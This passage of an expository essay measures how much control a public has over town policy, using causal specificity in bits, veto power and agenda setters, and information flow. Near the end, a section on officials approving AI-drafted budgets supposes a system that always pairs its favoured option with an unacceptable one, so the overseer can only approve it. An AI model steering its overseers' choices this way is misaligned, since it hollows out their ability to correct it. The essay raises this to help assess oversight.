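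The best measure depends on the question. Sprenger describes an assassin who poisons a king's wine while a reliable second assassin waits with a gun. The poison barely changes the chance that the king dies, so the difference is close to 0. But someone assigning blame may use p₁ alone, because they care more that death was nearly certain once the poison was in the wine. In the town, p₁ is the chance that residents get a library if they want one. It can be 1 even when engineers or councillors would have built the library anyway, just as congruence can be perfect without any influence.

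### Shares of variance

Researchers also describe influence by saying that a cause accounts for some percentage of the variation in an outcome. The variance of Y, the average squared distance from its mean, splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | X)) + Var(E(Y | X)).

The last term is the variance of Y's average across different values of X. Dividing it by Var(Y) gives the share of variance that goes with X. It is tempting to call this the share that X causes, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this is wrong in general. It is right if the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes and X is independent of the others. Then the share is

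β² Var(X) / Var(Y),

and setting X to a fixed value would reduce the variance of Y by exactly this proportion.

Suppose library spending is the average of what residents want and what councillors want, and each group's wishes have variance V. If the groups form their views independently, the variance of spending is V/2 and each group accounts for half of it, whichever way one does the calculation. Now let both groups take their views from the same newspaper, so that their wishes are always identical. The variance of spending becomes V. Three ways of finding the residents' share, which agreed before, now give different answers:

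- Residents' wishes predict spending perfectly, so the share of variance that goes with them is 100%.
- Fixing residents' wishes by intervention would leave only the councillors' half of the sum to vary, with variance V/4, so the variance would fall by 75%.
- The formula with β² gives 25%.

The same figures apply to councillors, so the two groups' shares add up to 200%, 150% or 50%. No amount of data could show which share is correct, because the variation that the two groups produce together can't be divided between them.

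Even when the causes are independent, a variance share is small wherever opinion has varied little, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if opinion changed a lot. Correlations have the same drawback, and when the relation is linear, the variance share is the square of the correlation.

### When opposite effects cancel

Average effects and variance shares can both be zero even when opinion matters a great deal. Suppose two parties, the Greens and the Blues, each govern a town half the time, regardless of what residents want. The Greens fund a library exactly when the majority wants one, and the Blues exactly when the majority doesn't. The chance that the library is built is then 1/2 whether or not the majority wants it, so the average causal effect of majority opinion is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

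A change in the majority's wishes would reverse the decision every year, but the other measures so far don't detect this dependence either. The ratio is 1, the causal power is 0, the majority's wishes account for none of the variance in the outcome, and the mutual information between wishes and outcomes is 0 bits. Janzing and colleagues use an example of the same form to reject average effects and variance shares as measures of an arrow's strength. They propose measuring what changes when one cuts the arrow.

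Partial cancellation is harder to notice. If the Greens obeyed the majority and the Blues ignored it, the average effect would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the Greens governed three-quarters of the time and the Blues always defied the majority. The average effect doesn't distinguish these two towns, though the difference would probably matter to residents.

The usual reply is to report the effect separately for each condition, here +1 under the Greens and −1 under the Blues. Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* recounts how philosophers debated a version of this problem in the 1980s. Nancy Cartwright held that a cause must raise the probability of its effect whatever the background conditions. On that view, the majority's wish for a library doesn't cause libraries in the town as a whole. John Dupré thought average effects were acceptable. Ellery Eells called them "a sorry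 excuse for a causal concept" and would have divided the town's history into two populations, one for each party, so that the cause had a consistent role within each.

Weinberger argues that causal graphs remove much of the reason for this dispute. An arrow from opinion to policy means that opinion makes a difference, without specifying whether it raises or lowers the chance of a library. Researchers can then estimate an average effect without confounding and separately ask how the effect varies. In the town, the average of zero correctly answers a narrow question. Campaigners who must change people's minds before they know which party will govern should expect no overall change in the chance of a library. But campaigners who know the Blues will govern could get their library by persuading residents to oppose it.

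Reporting by condition works only if researchers have identified the conditions that matter. If an obedient faction and a defiant one took turns leading the Blues, their opposite effects would cancel out, and the average effect under the Blues would itself be zero. Researchers could keep dividing the cases until each was unique, but then they would have no data from which to estimate the effects.

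The conditions may also depend on opinion. Suppose that the Greens win 80% of elections when the majority wants a library, because residents trust them to build it, and 50% when it doesn't. Wanting a library now raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.8, since the Blues win half of the elections when the majority doesn't want one, and then build it. The effects under each party are still +1 and −1, but calculating the total effect of 0.3 also requires knowing how opinion changes who governs.

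## How finely a cause controls its effect

An average causal effect compares only two settings of a cause at a time. In the four-option town, there are six pairs of wishes to compare, each with its own effects on the chances of roads, a park, a library and a bus line. No single effect shows how finely residents control the budget, because that depends on whether different wishes lead to different budgets across all four options. Philosophers call this property specificity and have studied it mostly in biology, where they disagree about whether genes have a special place among the causes of an organism's development.

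### Influence and Woodward's condition

*What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) reviews the main definitions. David Lewis published one in 2000, which he called influence. A cause influences an effect if the cause could have been slightly different in a substantial range of ways, and the effect would have differed correspondingly in at least some of them. Residents who want to spend $20 per head on the library influence the council if it would have spent $21 had they wanted $21, and $22 had they wanted $22. Lewis meant this as a definition of causation itself. Most philosophers think it fails at that, but it is useful for comparing causes.

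James Woodward adapted the idea for this purpose in 2010, in a condition called INF. It requires a mapping from states of the cause to states of the effect, which describes what would happen under interventions. A cause is more specific the better the mapping meets these conditions:

- The cause and the effect each have many possible states.
- Each state of the cause always leads to the same state of the effect.
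- Few states of the cause share an effect.
- Some state of the cause leads to each state of the effect, or at least to most of them.

The council that follows the public with probability 0.7 fails the second condition, because the same wish leads to different budgets in different years. The council that builds a library when residents want one and otherwise repairs the roads fails the third, because three wishes lead to the same budget. It also fails the fourth, because no wish produces a park or a bus line. INF also has a clause about time and place, under which residents would have finer control if changing their minds earlier also changed the budget earlier. Weber (2017) points out in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* that Woodward dropped Lewis's requirement that the alternatives be close to each other, so a switch from a library to a bus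 line counts as much as a switch from $20 to $21.

Woodward also described another kind of specificity, in which a cause has only one effect and that effect has no other cause. Smoking isn't specific in this sense, because it causes heart disease as well as lung cancer, and asbestos also causes lung cancer. Similarly, residents' wishes may affect house prices as well as the budget, and engineers may also affect the budget. Neither would make residents' control over the budget less fine.

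Specificity also differs from stability, which Calcott (2017) describes as how robust a causal relationship is across contexts. If a council carries out whichever of the four options residents choose under the Greens but ignores their choice under the Blues, residents have fine-grained control while the Greens govern, but that control isn't stable. Calcott distinguishes both specificity and stability from proportionality, a match between the levels of detail used to describe cause and effect.

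### Measuring specificity in bits

INF doesn't give a number. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed one, the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect. For the town, the calculation has four steps:

1. Decide how often interventions set residents' favourite to each option.
2. Find the probability of each budget after each intervention, Pr(o | do(p)).
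3. Average these probabilities, weighted by how often each intervention occurs, and calculate the entropy of the result, H(O).
4. Calculate the entropy of the budget separately for each wish, average these entropies with the same weights, and subtract the average from H(O).

In symbols,

I(do(P); O) = H(O) − H(O | do(P)).

For the town where residents and councillors all copy the newspaper, this gives 0 bits, although the ordinary mutual information is 2 bits.

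The conditional entropy H(O | do(P)) separates councils whose budgets vary because wishes vary from councils whose budgets vary for other reasons. With all four wishes equally likely, five councils compare as follows:

| Council's rule | H(O) | H(O given do(P)) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delivers the favourite | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Delivers the favourite with probability 0.7, each other option with probability 0.1 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
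| Library if residents want one, otherwise roads | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Library if residents want a library or park, otherwise roads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Library or park at random if residents want either, otherwise roads or bus line at random | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The third council is more specific than the second, even though it gives residents their favourite in only 50% of years, compared with 70% for the second. The third council follows a crude rule reliably, and the second council's unreliability loses more bits than the third's crudeness.

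A high conditional entropy doesn't show why residents' wishes only partly determine the budget. The second council might be unreliable every year, or the Greens might govern in six years out of ten and always obey residents, while the Blues pick one of the four options at random. The overall probabilities would be the same. Someone who knew which party governed would find 2 bits of control under the Greens and none under the Blues, an average of 1.2 bits. The figure of 0.64 bits is lower because it is calculated without that knowledge. An unstable relationship can therefore look like an unspecific one when researchers pool data from different conditions.

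### Which wishes to count, and how often

Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity isn't well defined until someone chooses a probability distribution over its states, which is the first step of the calculation.

If the council always delivers the favourite, the budget is as uncertain as the residents' wishes, so specificity depends on how likely each wish is, even though the council's rule stays the same. Specificity is 2 bits if all four wishes are equally likely, 1.36 bits if residents want roads in 70% of years and each other option in 10%, and about 0.24 bits if those figures are 97% and 1%. It is 0 if residents always want roads.

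Comparing scores between towns can therefore mislead. A council that obeyed residents nine years in ten, in a town where all four wishes were equally common, would score 1.37 bits, slightly more than the perfectly obedient council scores in the town where opinion is split 70/10/10/10. Comparing the councils, rather than the towns' opinions, requires using the same distribution of wishes for both.

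One option is to treat all states of the cause as equally likely. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, uses this distribution because it favours no state over any other and best fits Woodward's idea. If the public rarely changes its mind, the resulting 2 bits describe how finely the council would respond if it did. Records with few changes of mind may not reveal this. The figure also depends on the list of options. If the list included twelve more projects that the obedient council would also deliver, its score would rise to 4 bits, even if nobody in the town would ever want those projects.

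Another option is to weight each state of the cause by how often it actually occurs. The result then measures how much of the variety in actual budgets is produced by residents' wishes. If residents never change their minds, the result is 0 under any council. That may be the right answer for a historian explaining why budgets differed from year to year, but it is a poor guide to what residents could achieve.

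Weber (2016), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects that figures based on actual frequencies depend too much on context to be compared systematically, and prefers to count only relevant possible variation. In biology, he suggests, this means changes that natural processes have a non-negligible chance of producing and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. Without some such limit, too many causes would qualify as specific. For example, cells use molecules called transfer RNAs to match pieces of genetic code to the building blocks of proteins. If someone could rearrange all the matches after every step of assembly, they could make any protein from any gene, and transfer RNAs would be as specific as genes. Similarly, the clerk who types the town's budget could produce any budget by pressing different keys, but few people would conclude that the typing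 controls spending in the way residents' wishes might.

For a public, relevant variation might mean changes of mind that events, arguments or campaigns could plausibly cause while the town's institutions kept working as usual. If residents could realistically come to want only roads or a bus line, and both were equally likely, the obedient council's specificity would be 1 bit. This definition seems the most useful for a public that rarely changes its mind but could. However, analysts must judge which changes are plausible, and their judgement can hide a loss of control. If they rule out the wish for a library because the newspaper has campaigned against libraries for decades, a council's unwillingness to build one would not lower its score.

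Weber later looked for a clearer standard than what is normal. Drawing on Huber's formal logic of biological possibility, he treats one genome as more or less possible relative to another according to how much editing it takes to turn the first into the second. Similarly, one could ask how many residents would have to change their minds before the town's favourite changed. If 40% want roads, 35% a bus line, 20% a library and 5% a park, the bus line would become the favourite if slightly more than 2.5% of residents switched to it from roads. The park would need nearly 22% of residents to switch to it. This approach makes plausibility a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no judgement, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of change counts, since residents may find it easier to switch from roads to a bus line than from roads to a library.

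### A fly gene with 38,016 variants

The choice of distribution decided a dispute about genes. Before a cell makes a protein, it copies a gene into RNA. In many organisms it then splices the RNA, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest. Cells can splice the RNA from the fruit fly gene DSCAM in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein.

Griffiths and colleagues compared the gene with the splicing process in the neurons of a fly's brain. The neurons all have the same version of the gene, so the gene's specificity was 0 bits. The specificity of splicing was 15.2 bits, the entropy of 38,016 equally likely variants. For a class of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 variants each, the figures were much closer, at 6.6 bits for DNA and 7.2 for splicing.

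Weber replies that these figures don't measure actual variation, because some variants are probably much more common than others. His larger objection is that the comparison leaves out what could have varied. Mutation could give the gene many other sequences, but a change to the splicing machinery would probably produce no new variants from the same gene, because the RNA carries only one set of marks that show where to cut. If the machinery stopped recognising those marks, splicing would stop. When he counts relevant possible variation, he finds that DNA and the RNA copied from it are the most specific causes of a protein's sequence.

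The two calculations answer different questions. Splicing explains why neurons in the same fly's brain make different proteins, since they all have the same gene, but a different gene might still have changed those proteins. Similarly, if a public has wanted road repairs every year on record, its wishes can't explain any differences in repairs between years, but the repairs might still have been different if the public hadn't wanted them.

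Weber also argues that Griffiths and colleagues misread the philosopher Kenneth Waters, whose work inspired their use of actual variation. Waters required a cause to vary in the population under study, but he measured its specificity over possible values, including some that never occurred. Someone applying Waters's approach to the town would need some residents to have changed their minds, as evidence that residents' wishes make a difference, and would then assess how finely the council would respond to other possible changes.

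### Range and one-to-one matching

Even with an agreed distribution, different kinds of council can get the same score. The last two councils in the table both score 1 bit, although one of them is perfectly predictable. An obedient council in a town with only two options would also score 1 bit.

In an example from Bourrat, one strain of bacteria has four versions of a gene, two of which make it resistant to an antibiotic. Another strain has two versions, one of which makes it resistant. The gene has 1 bit of specificity for resistance in both strains, but switching to a different version at random changes resistance two times out of three in the first strain and every time in the second.

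He argues that mutual information measures only a cause's range of influence, and proposes a second quantity to measure how far its states match those of the effect one to one. (This matching is between values of the two variables, unlike Woodward's idea of one cause with one effect, which mainly concerns the variables themselves.) The quantity is the variation of information:

VI = H(O | do(P)) + H(do(P) | O).

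The first term is the uncertainty about the budget after someone has set the wish. The second is the uncertainty about which wish they set, given the budget. Both are zero only if each wish leads to its own budget every time, so a higher figure means a worse match.

The council that builds a library when residents want a library or a park, and otherwise repairs the roads, has a variation of information of 1 bit. The first term is 0, and the second is 1 because each budget could have come from either of two wishes. For the council that picks at random within each pair, both terms are 1 and the total is 2 bits. Obedient councils score 0 whether they offer two options or four, so Bourrat also wants to report mutual information. To compare scores above zero, he divides them by the joint entropy of cause and effect, which gives 1/2 for the council that chooses between a library and roads, and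 2/3 for the one that picks at random.

The result depends on how one groups the wishes. Merging "library" with "park" and "roads" with "bus line" would turn the predictable council into a perfect one-to-one match with no loss of mutual information, but it would also hide that residents who want a park never get one. Bourrat advises using the same kind of intervention for all the cases being compared, which for town councils would mean the same list of options.

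Ferreira Ruiz argues that the problem lies in the concept of specificity itself, because every definition combines two components. Repertoire is the number of possible states of the cause and the effect, and connectedness is how close the mapping between them is to one-to-one. Neither implies the other. If a council obeys its residents but has only two options, connectedness is perfect and the repertoire is the smallest useful one. The residents' control could therefore be called maximally specific by connectedness or minimally specific by repertoire.

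Her example is a car radio. One radio has 20 dial positions and 20 stations, and another has four of each. A third has 20 positions, but 12 of them play the same Genesis programme, three play the same country music programme, and the other five each play a different programme. If all positions are equally likely, the first radio has 4.32 bits of specificity, measured by mutual information, the second has 2 and the third has 1.93. The second and third therefore score almost the same, although the second has a few positions that each play a different station and the third has many positions that mostly duplicate each other.

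She concludes that mutual information misrepresents both components. She is right that the same score can come from very different combinations of repertoire and connectedness, but she goes too far in objecting that the number of states of the cause plays no role. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the cause, so residents who could only answer yes or no would never have more than 1 bit of control.

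She also denies that specificity depends on how probable the cause's states are. Turning the dial to a given position would bring in the same station however rarely anyone turned it there. This is a good reason to report the full table of budget probabilities for each wish, which requires no distribution over wishes. Condensing the table into an average means deciding how much each wish counts, even if they all count equally.

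According to Ferreira Ruiz, researchers can either treat repertoire and connectedness as separate properties or keep the combined idea and accept that it won't always rank one cause above another. Measuring the two separately is more useful for a town, because giving an erratic council more options would not make it more reliable.

### Distances and stakes

Specificity in bits does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose residents are equally likely to want to spend $20, $30, $40 or $50 per head on the library. One council spends what they want with probability 0.7, and otherwise swaps $20 with $30, or $40 with $50. A second council is equally reliable but swaps $20 with $40, or $30 with $50. Both have about 1.12 bits of specificity, but the first council's spending differs from what residents want by an average of $3 per head, and the second's by $6.

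Bits also don't measure how much people care about a decision. If a council let residents choose among 16 colours for the park benches and always used their favourite, they would have 4 bits of control if all colours were equally likely. They would have at most 1 bit if the council let them decide whether to keep the hospital open. Most residents would rather have control over the hospital, but one could learn this only by asking how much each decision matters to them.

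Using actual frequencies makes this worse when important wishes are rare. If residents demand flood defences in one year out of a hundred, a council that always responds scores only about 0.08 bits higher than one that never does, even if the defences save the town.

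## Veto power and steering power

Much of people's control over institutions is the power to stop things. Voters can reject a tax, a president can veto a bill, and an official can refuse to sign a permit, but none of them gets to choose what happens instead. A measure of fine-grained control should rank such powers below the power to choose among options. Specificity, the number of bits that interventions on a cause convey about its effect, usually ranks them this way. But it sometimes ranks a veto higher, and it can give a score near zero to a veto that matters a great deal to the people who hold it.

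### A gate and a dial

Suppose residents choose which of the four projects the town will build, but a state treasury either releases the money or freezes it for the year. The treasury can block the residents' choice but can't replace it with another project, so there are five possible outcomes: the four projects and no project. Suppose also that the treasury's decision doesn't depend on what residents want, and that they are equally likely to want each of the four projects.

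Let g be the probability that the treasury releases the money. The outcome always reveals whether it did, so the gate's specificity is the full entropy of its two positions:

−g log₂ g − (1 − g) log₂(1 − g).

The dial determines which of the four projects the town builds, a choice worth 2 bits, but only in years when the gate is open. The dial's specificity is therefore 2g.

| How often the gate is open | Gate | Dial |
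|---|---|---|
| 25% of years | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

*Measuring Causal Specificity* uses the same structure to describe how cells copy DNA into RNA. The gate is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, and the dial is the DNA sequence. The two score equally when the gate is open half the time, although one would expect the dial to score much higher because it has more positions and each leads to a different product.

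The tie arises because a cause's specificity depends on how often other causes block it. Residents have 2 bits of control in the half of years when the money arrives and none in the others, which averages to 1 bit. The treasury's decision matters every year, but it can't convey more than 1 bit because it has only two values. If there were 16 projects to choose from and the money still arrived half the time, the residents' choice would convey 2 bits on average and the treasury's decision would still convey 1.

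The treasury scores 0.29 bits when it releases the money in 95% of years, but it has lost no power, because it could still freeze the money every year. The score is low only because it is calculated from actual frequencies, as with residents who rarely change their minds.

### A public that can only refuse

In the next case, residents no longer choose the project either. Each year, an outside agent proposes one of the four options at random. Residents may exclude one option in advance, and if the agent proposes that one, the town builds nothing.

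If residents exclude the park, the possible results are roads, a library, a bus line and nothing, each with probability 1/4, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If all four exclusions are equally likely, then before the exclusion is known, each project has probability 3/16 and building nothing has probability 1/4, so the uncertainty is 2.31 bits. Knowing the residents' choice therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.31 bits, compared with 2 bits when they choose the project themselves.

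Residents of this town still have four choices. They lose control because their choice changes the outcome only one year in four, and even then they get nothing rather than something they want.

The figure also depends on how the agent chooses. If the agent had to draw again from the other three options whenever it hit the excluded one, the veto would convey 0.42 bits. If the agent instead always proposed its favourite among the options residents allow, and liked roads best and a park second best, the veto would convey 0.81 bits, because chance would no longer affect the outcome. But residents could then bring about only two results, a park if they excluded roads and roads if they excluded anything else, so they would still have no way to get a library.

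### Stopping the worst outcome

Bits don't measure the stakes, so they also don't show how much a veto is worth. Suppose roads, a park and a library would each be worth $10 per head more than building nothing, but the bus line comes with a contract that would cost each resident $1,000. If residents had no say, the random proposals would cost each of them $242.50 a year on average. With a veto on the bus line, each would gain an average of $7.50 a year, and by choosing the project themselves, each would gain $10. The veto therefore provides 99% of the benefit of full control with 16% of the bits. Because residents would exclude the bus line every year, the veto's specificity at actual frequencies would be zero.

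In other towns a veto is worthless. If the four projects were worth $40, $30, $20 and $10 more than nothing, random proposals would bring $25 on average. Vetoing the worst project would reduce this to $22.50, because residents would get nothing instead of $10 whenever it was proposed. Residents with only a veto would do best never to use it, while residents who could choose the project would get $40.

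Philosophers of biology have had a related argument about switches. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* gives the usual reason for preferring causes with fine-grained influence, using a refrigerator whose thermostat has six settings. The dial offers more ways to change the temperature than an on/off switch, and knowing how it works lets someone answer more questions about what would happen if the setting changed. But if the refrigerator catches fire, being able to unplug it matters more than fine control of its temperature.

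Baxter defends switch-like control in *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, a talk in the Philosophy of Science Association's 2018 symposium *Causal and Informational Specificity in Biological Practice*. She considers loss-of-function studies, a central method in modern biology, in which biologists disable a gene and look for what goes wrong. She argues that specificity doesn't explain why biologists single out genes in these studies. Her argument supports treating the power to switch something off as a separate kind of control, instead of as a poor version of the power to adjust it. But her claim is about scientific explanation, and doesn't establish that a veto is valuable.

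### Who decides what yes and no lead to

A simple signal can start a complicated process. In a developing embryo, a signal from one group of cells starts the formation of almost the whole body, including the nervous system. The embryologist Hans Spemann called these cells the "organizer", which suggested that they gave detailed instructions. Biologists were surprised to learn that the signal is fairly simple and only turns on what the receiving cells can already do. They call such a cause permissive, and a cause that directs the details instructive.

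In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott rejects Woodward's suggestion that instructive causes are simply more specific than permissive ones. In his analysis, a permissive cause is a precise switch, in which each state leads to exactly one effect, although several states may lead to the same one. An instructive cause is highly specific, but it controls the relation between another cause and its effect. DNA is instructive in this sense because changes to it can alter which complex states the switch turns on.

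Similarly, suppose planners choose one project for the town to build if residents vote yes and a different one if they vote no. With four possible projects, there are 12 such ballots. If all 12 are equally likely, and so are the two votes, the planners' choice of ballot conveys 1 bit about what the town builds. The vote also conveys 1 bit to someone who has seen the ballot. These figures are equal, but they leave out the planners' control over what a vote will do, which is about 3.6 bits. Residents have none of this control, so they cannot vote for a library if planners leave it off the ballot.

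Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, argues that comparing the two causes directly is enough, as long as one uses two measures. A permissive cause would then have both a narrower range of influence and a worse one-to-one match with its effects. Calcott replies that the second measure isn't independent of the first. Subtracting Bourrat's normalised variation of information from 1 gives

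I(do(C); E) / H(do(C), E),

for a cause C and effect E, which is the mutual information divided by the joint entropy.

Bourrat also likens permissive causes to background conditions, such as the oxygen that a match needs to burn. Calcott objects that the embryo's signal is permissive even though it is a trigger, like striking the match. His point clearly applies to ballots too, since a yes vote triggers the project but gives voters no part in designing it.

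### Take-it-or-leave-it budgets

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on proposals written by someone who knows what voters want and has their own goals. This agenda setter, typically a school superintendent, proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Voters approve or reject it by majority. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as zero or last year's budget. Two candidates competing for office would each have reason to offer the median voter's preferred budget, which as many voters would want to raise as to lower. The setter has no competitor, so voters can't hold out for a better offer.

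Suppose the median voter wants to spend $30 per head, and all voters mind overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is $20, the median voter will accept any budget from $20 to $40, because none of these is further from $30 than the fallback is. In general, if m is the median wish and r is the fallback, the setter can get a budget as large as 2m − r whenever r is below m. If r is at or above m, no larger budget can pass and spending stays at r.

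| Fallback | Spending | Distance from the median wish |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | $30 |
| $10 | $50 | $20 |
| $25 | $35 | $5 |
| $30 | $30 | $0 |
| $45 | $45 | $15 |

The worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract by threatening voters with it. Romer and Rosenthal therefore reach a conclusion they call seemingly perverse, that a large majority may be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without a vote. When voters must approve every dollar, the fallback is zero and they pay $60. If they give up part of their veto and let the superintendent spend the first $25 without a vote, they pay $35, which is much closer to the budget they want.

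In the model, a bare veto can also make spending very sensitive to preferences. With a fallback of $0, each extra dollar that the median voter wants adds two dollars to the budget. If the median wish is equally likely to be $20, $30, $40 or $50, spending will be $40, $60, $80 or $100, so preferences convey the full 2 bits, as they would under a perfectly obedient council. But spending is always double what the median voter wants. With a fallback of $55, none of those four wishes would change spending, because the setter would never propose a cut.

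Voters in the first case have this influence without ever using their veto, because the setter anticipates what they will accept. They approve every budget, so someone who treated the recorded votes as the cause would find no variation in them and wrongly conclude that the public had no influence.

Citizens' initiatives break the setter's monopoly on proposals, which may help explain why Matsusaka found more congruence in states that allow them.

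### School-budget votes in Oregon and New York

Romer and Rosenthal proposed Oregon as a test. School districts there could raise a certain amount without a vote. The state calculated this amount from a 1916 base that grew by 6% a year. The base varied widely between districts and superintendents in the 1970s could not change it, which made it easier to separate the effect of this fallback amount from the effect of what officials wanted.

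In its simplest form, the model predicts that every proposal passes by a very small margin, because a setter with full information would ask for the most that half the voters will accept. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. Only 69 passed a budget on the first attempt, while 25 needed two attempts, 13 needed three and 4 needed four. Superintendents evidently did not know exactly what voters would accept. Some failures may also have been deliberate gambles, since a superintendent who can try again has reason to ask for more at first and reduce the request later. Ladha and colleagues found no sign that superintendents learned from failed votes.

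The fallback still mattered. In earlier estimates from Oregon, which Ladha and colleagues review, the threat was particularly strong when the fallback was too low to keep schools open. Failed votes rarely closed schools, but in some districts they did so for several months. Voters also seemed largely unaware of the state aid their district received, and so thought the fallback was worse than it was. In the example above, a median voter who mistook a fallback of $20 for one of $10 would accept a budget of $50 instead of $40. The strength of a veto therefore depends partly on whether the people holding it know what will happen if they use it.

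A later change in the law came closer to an intervention on the fallback. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compares Oregon's school budgets before and after 1987. Until then, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Voters could approve or reject budgets in both periods, but Corcoran and colleagues found that the safety net sharply limited superintendents' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

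Officials don't all behave like the model's setter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley analysed votes in 544 New York school districts for the 1975–76 school year and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Romer and Rosenthal helped write all these studies of their own theory, but *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* supports them with Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986. It also found that large districts used inadequate fallback budgets and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. Voters under the same rule can therefore have quite different amounts of control, depending on who writes the proposals.

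### Approving what an AI system has drafted

An official who signs or rejects decisions drafted by an AI system also has veto power. If the system drafts one of four equally likely budgets and the official approves 95% of drafts regardless of their content, her decisions provide 0.29 bits of information about the result, while whatever determines the drafts provides 1.9 bits.

An official's approval rate doesn't show how much protection she provides. One official might reject five drafts in a hundred at random, while another might reject the five that contain serious errors. A third might approve everything because the system has adapted to her earlier objections, so that her standards shape every draft, as voters' wishes did in the model of school budgets. Secretly adding drafts with known serious errors would distinguish the first two officials, because the first would reject about 5% of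 them and the second would reject them all. Testing the third official's influence would require changing the standards she applies and seeing whether later drafts change.

The fallback also matters here. While an office still has staff who can prepare a budget, the official can reject a poor draft without much trouble. If those staff have left, rejecting it may mean having no budget for months, so she has reason to sign drafts she would once have refused, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

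She would have more control if she could ask for a second draft than if she could only refuse the first. Suppose the system drafts two different budgets at random and she picks the one she prefers. If every ranking of the four options is equally likely, her ranking provides 0.54 bits of information about the result, compared with 0.31 if she can only reject her least favourite and leave the town with nothing. She gets her favourite half the time and never gets her least favourite, and the town always gets a budget. But this works only if the two drafts give her a real choice. If the system always paired the option it was built to favour with something unacceptable, she could do little more than approve that option.

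## Information flow and the most influence a cause could have

Information flow measures a cause's influence given how the cause actually varies, so the treasury's 0.29 bits reflect how rarely it freezes the money. Channel capacity measures the most influence a cause could have, however it varied.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, measure how far interventions on one variable change the probabilities of another. The information flow from the public's favourite option P to the council's choice O is

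I(P → O) = Σ_p Pr(p) Σ_o Pr(o | do(p)) log₂ [Pr(o | do(p)) / Pr*(o)],

where Pr*(o) = Σ_p′ Pr(p′) Pr(o | do(p′)).

Pr(p) is how often residents actually have the wish p, and Pr(o | do(p)) is the chance of outcome o after an intervention gives them that wish. Pr*(o) is the average of these chances over all wishes. The logarithm compares Pr(o | do(p)) with Pr*(o), and is zero if setting the wish makes no difference.

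Information flow is specificity calculated with the actual frequencies of wishes. So if all four wishes are equally common, it is again 0.64 bits for the council that follows the public with probability 0.7.

### Holding other causes fixed

One can also ask how much information flows while an intervention holds other variables S at chosen values:

I(P → O | do(S)) = Σ_s Pr(s) Σ_p Pr(p | do(s)) Σ_o Pr(o | do(p, s)) log₂ [Pr(o | do(p, s)) / Pr*(o | do(s))].

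The calculation first sets S to a value s and weights each of the residents' wishes by how often it would then occur. With S still at s, it compares the outcome's chances under each wish with their average, as before. Finally, it averages the results over the values of S, weighted by how often each value actually occurs.

Ay and Polani illustrate this with four variables that are each 0 or 1. W is a fair coin flip, X and Y both copy W, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In a town, W could be whether the newspaper campaigns for a library or roads, X what residents want, and Y what the council builds. Z could be whether residents protest, which they do only if the council builds something they don't want. Because residents and the council both follow the newspaper, nobody ever protests.

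| Variables | Mutual information | Information flow |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| X and Y, with W known (or held fixed) | 0 | 0 |
| W and Z, with Y known (or held fixed) | 0 | 1 |

Residents' wishes perfectly predict what the council builds, but changing them would not change the budget. The newspaper's campaign doesn't help predict protests, because protests never happen. But if someone made the council build roads every year, a campaign for a library would cause a protest and a campaign for roads would not, so 1 bit would flow from the newspaper to protests. With nothing held fixed, this flow is 0, because the newspaper always sways residents and the council the same way.

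Media that shape both opinion and policy can therefore make the public look far more influential than it is. Suppose that residents of the four-option town always adopt the newspaper's favourite, and that the council follows residents in half of years and the newspaper in the other half. Residents always get what they want, so the mutual information between their wishes and the budget is 2 bits. But if an intervention set residents' favourite independently of the newspaper, the council would deliver that favourite with probability 0.625 and each other option with probability 0.125, so the information flow from residents to the budget is only 0.45 bits.

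The information flow from the newspaper to the budget is 2 bits, so the two flows sum to more than the budget's total uncertainty. Ay and Polani warn that information flows can't be added together the way amounts of water in a river can.

They also describe two systems with identical records but different information flows. Suppose residents and councillors in two towns again take their views from the newspaper, which campaigns for either a library or roads. In the first town, the council always builds what residents want. In the second, it does so when councillors agree with residents, and otherwise tosses a coin. Since residents and councillors never disagree, the two towns' records are the same. With councillors' views held fixed, though, 1 bit flows from residents to the budget in the first town and 0.31 bits in the second.

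Holding a variable fixed can reveal influence that otherwise cancels out. In the town where the Greens obey the majority and the Blues defy it, the flow from opinion to the budget is 0, but it is 1 bit if one holds the governing party fixed. It can also remove influence. If residents choose a project by ballot but can affect its location only through a planning committee, holding the committee's decision fixed leaves only their influence over the project. (Janzing and colleagues object that information flow violates some of the conditions they set for measuring the strength of a single arrow.)

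### Transfer entropy

Researchers who have only records of two series over time often use transfer entropy instead. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed it because mutual information with a time delay can't distinguish information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from residents' wishes to budgets is

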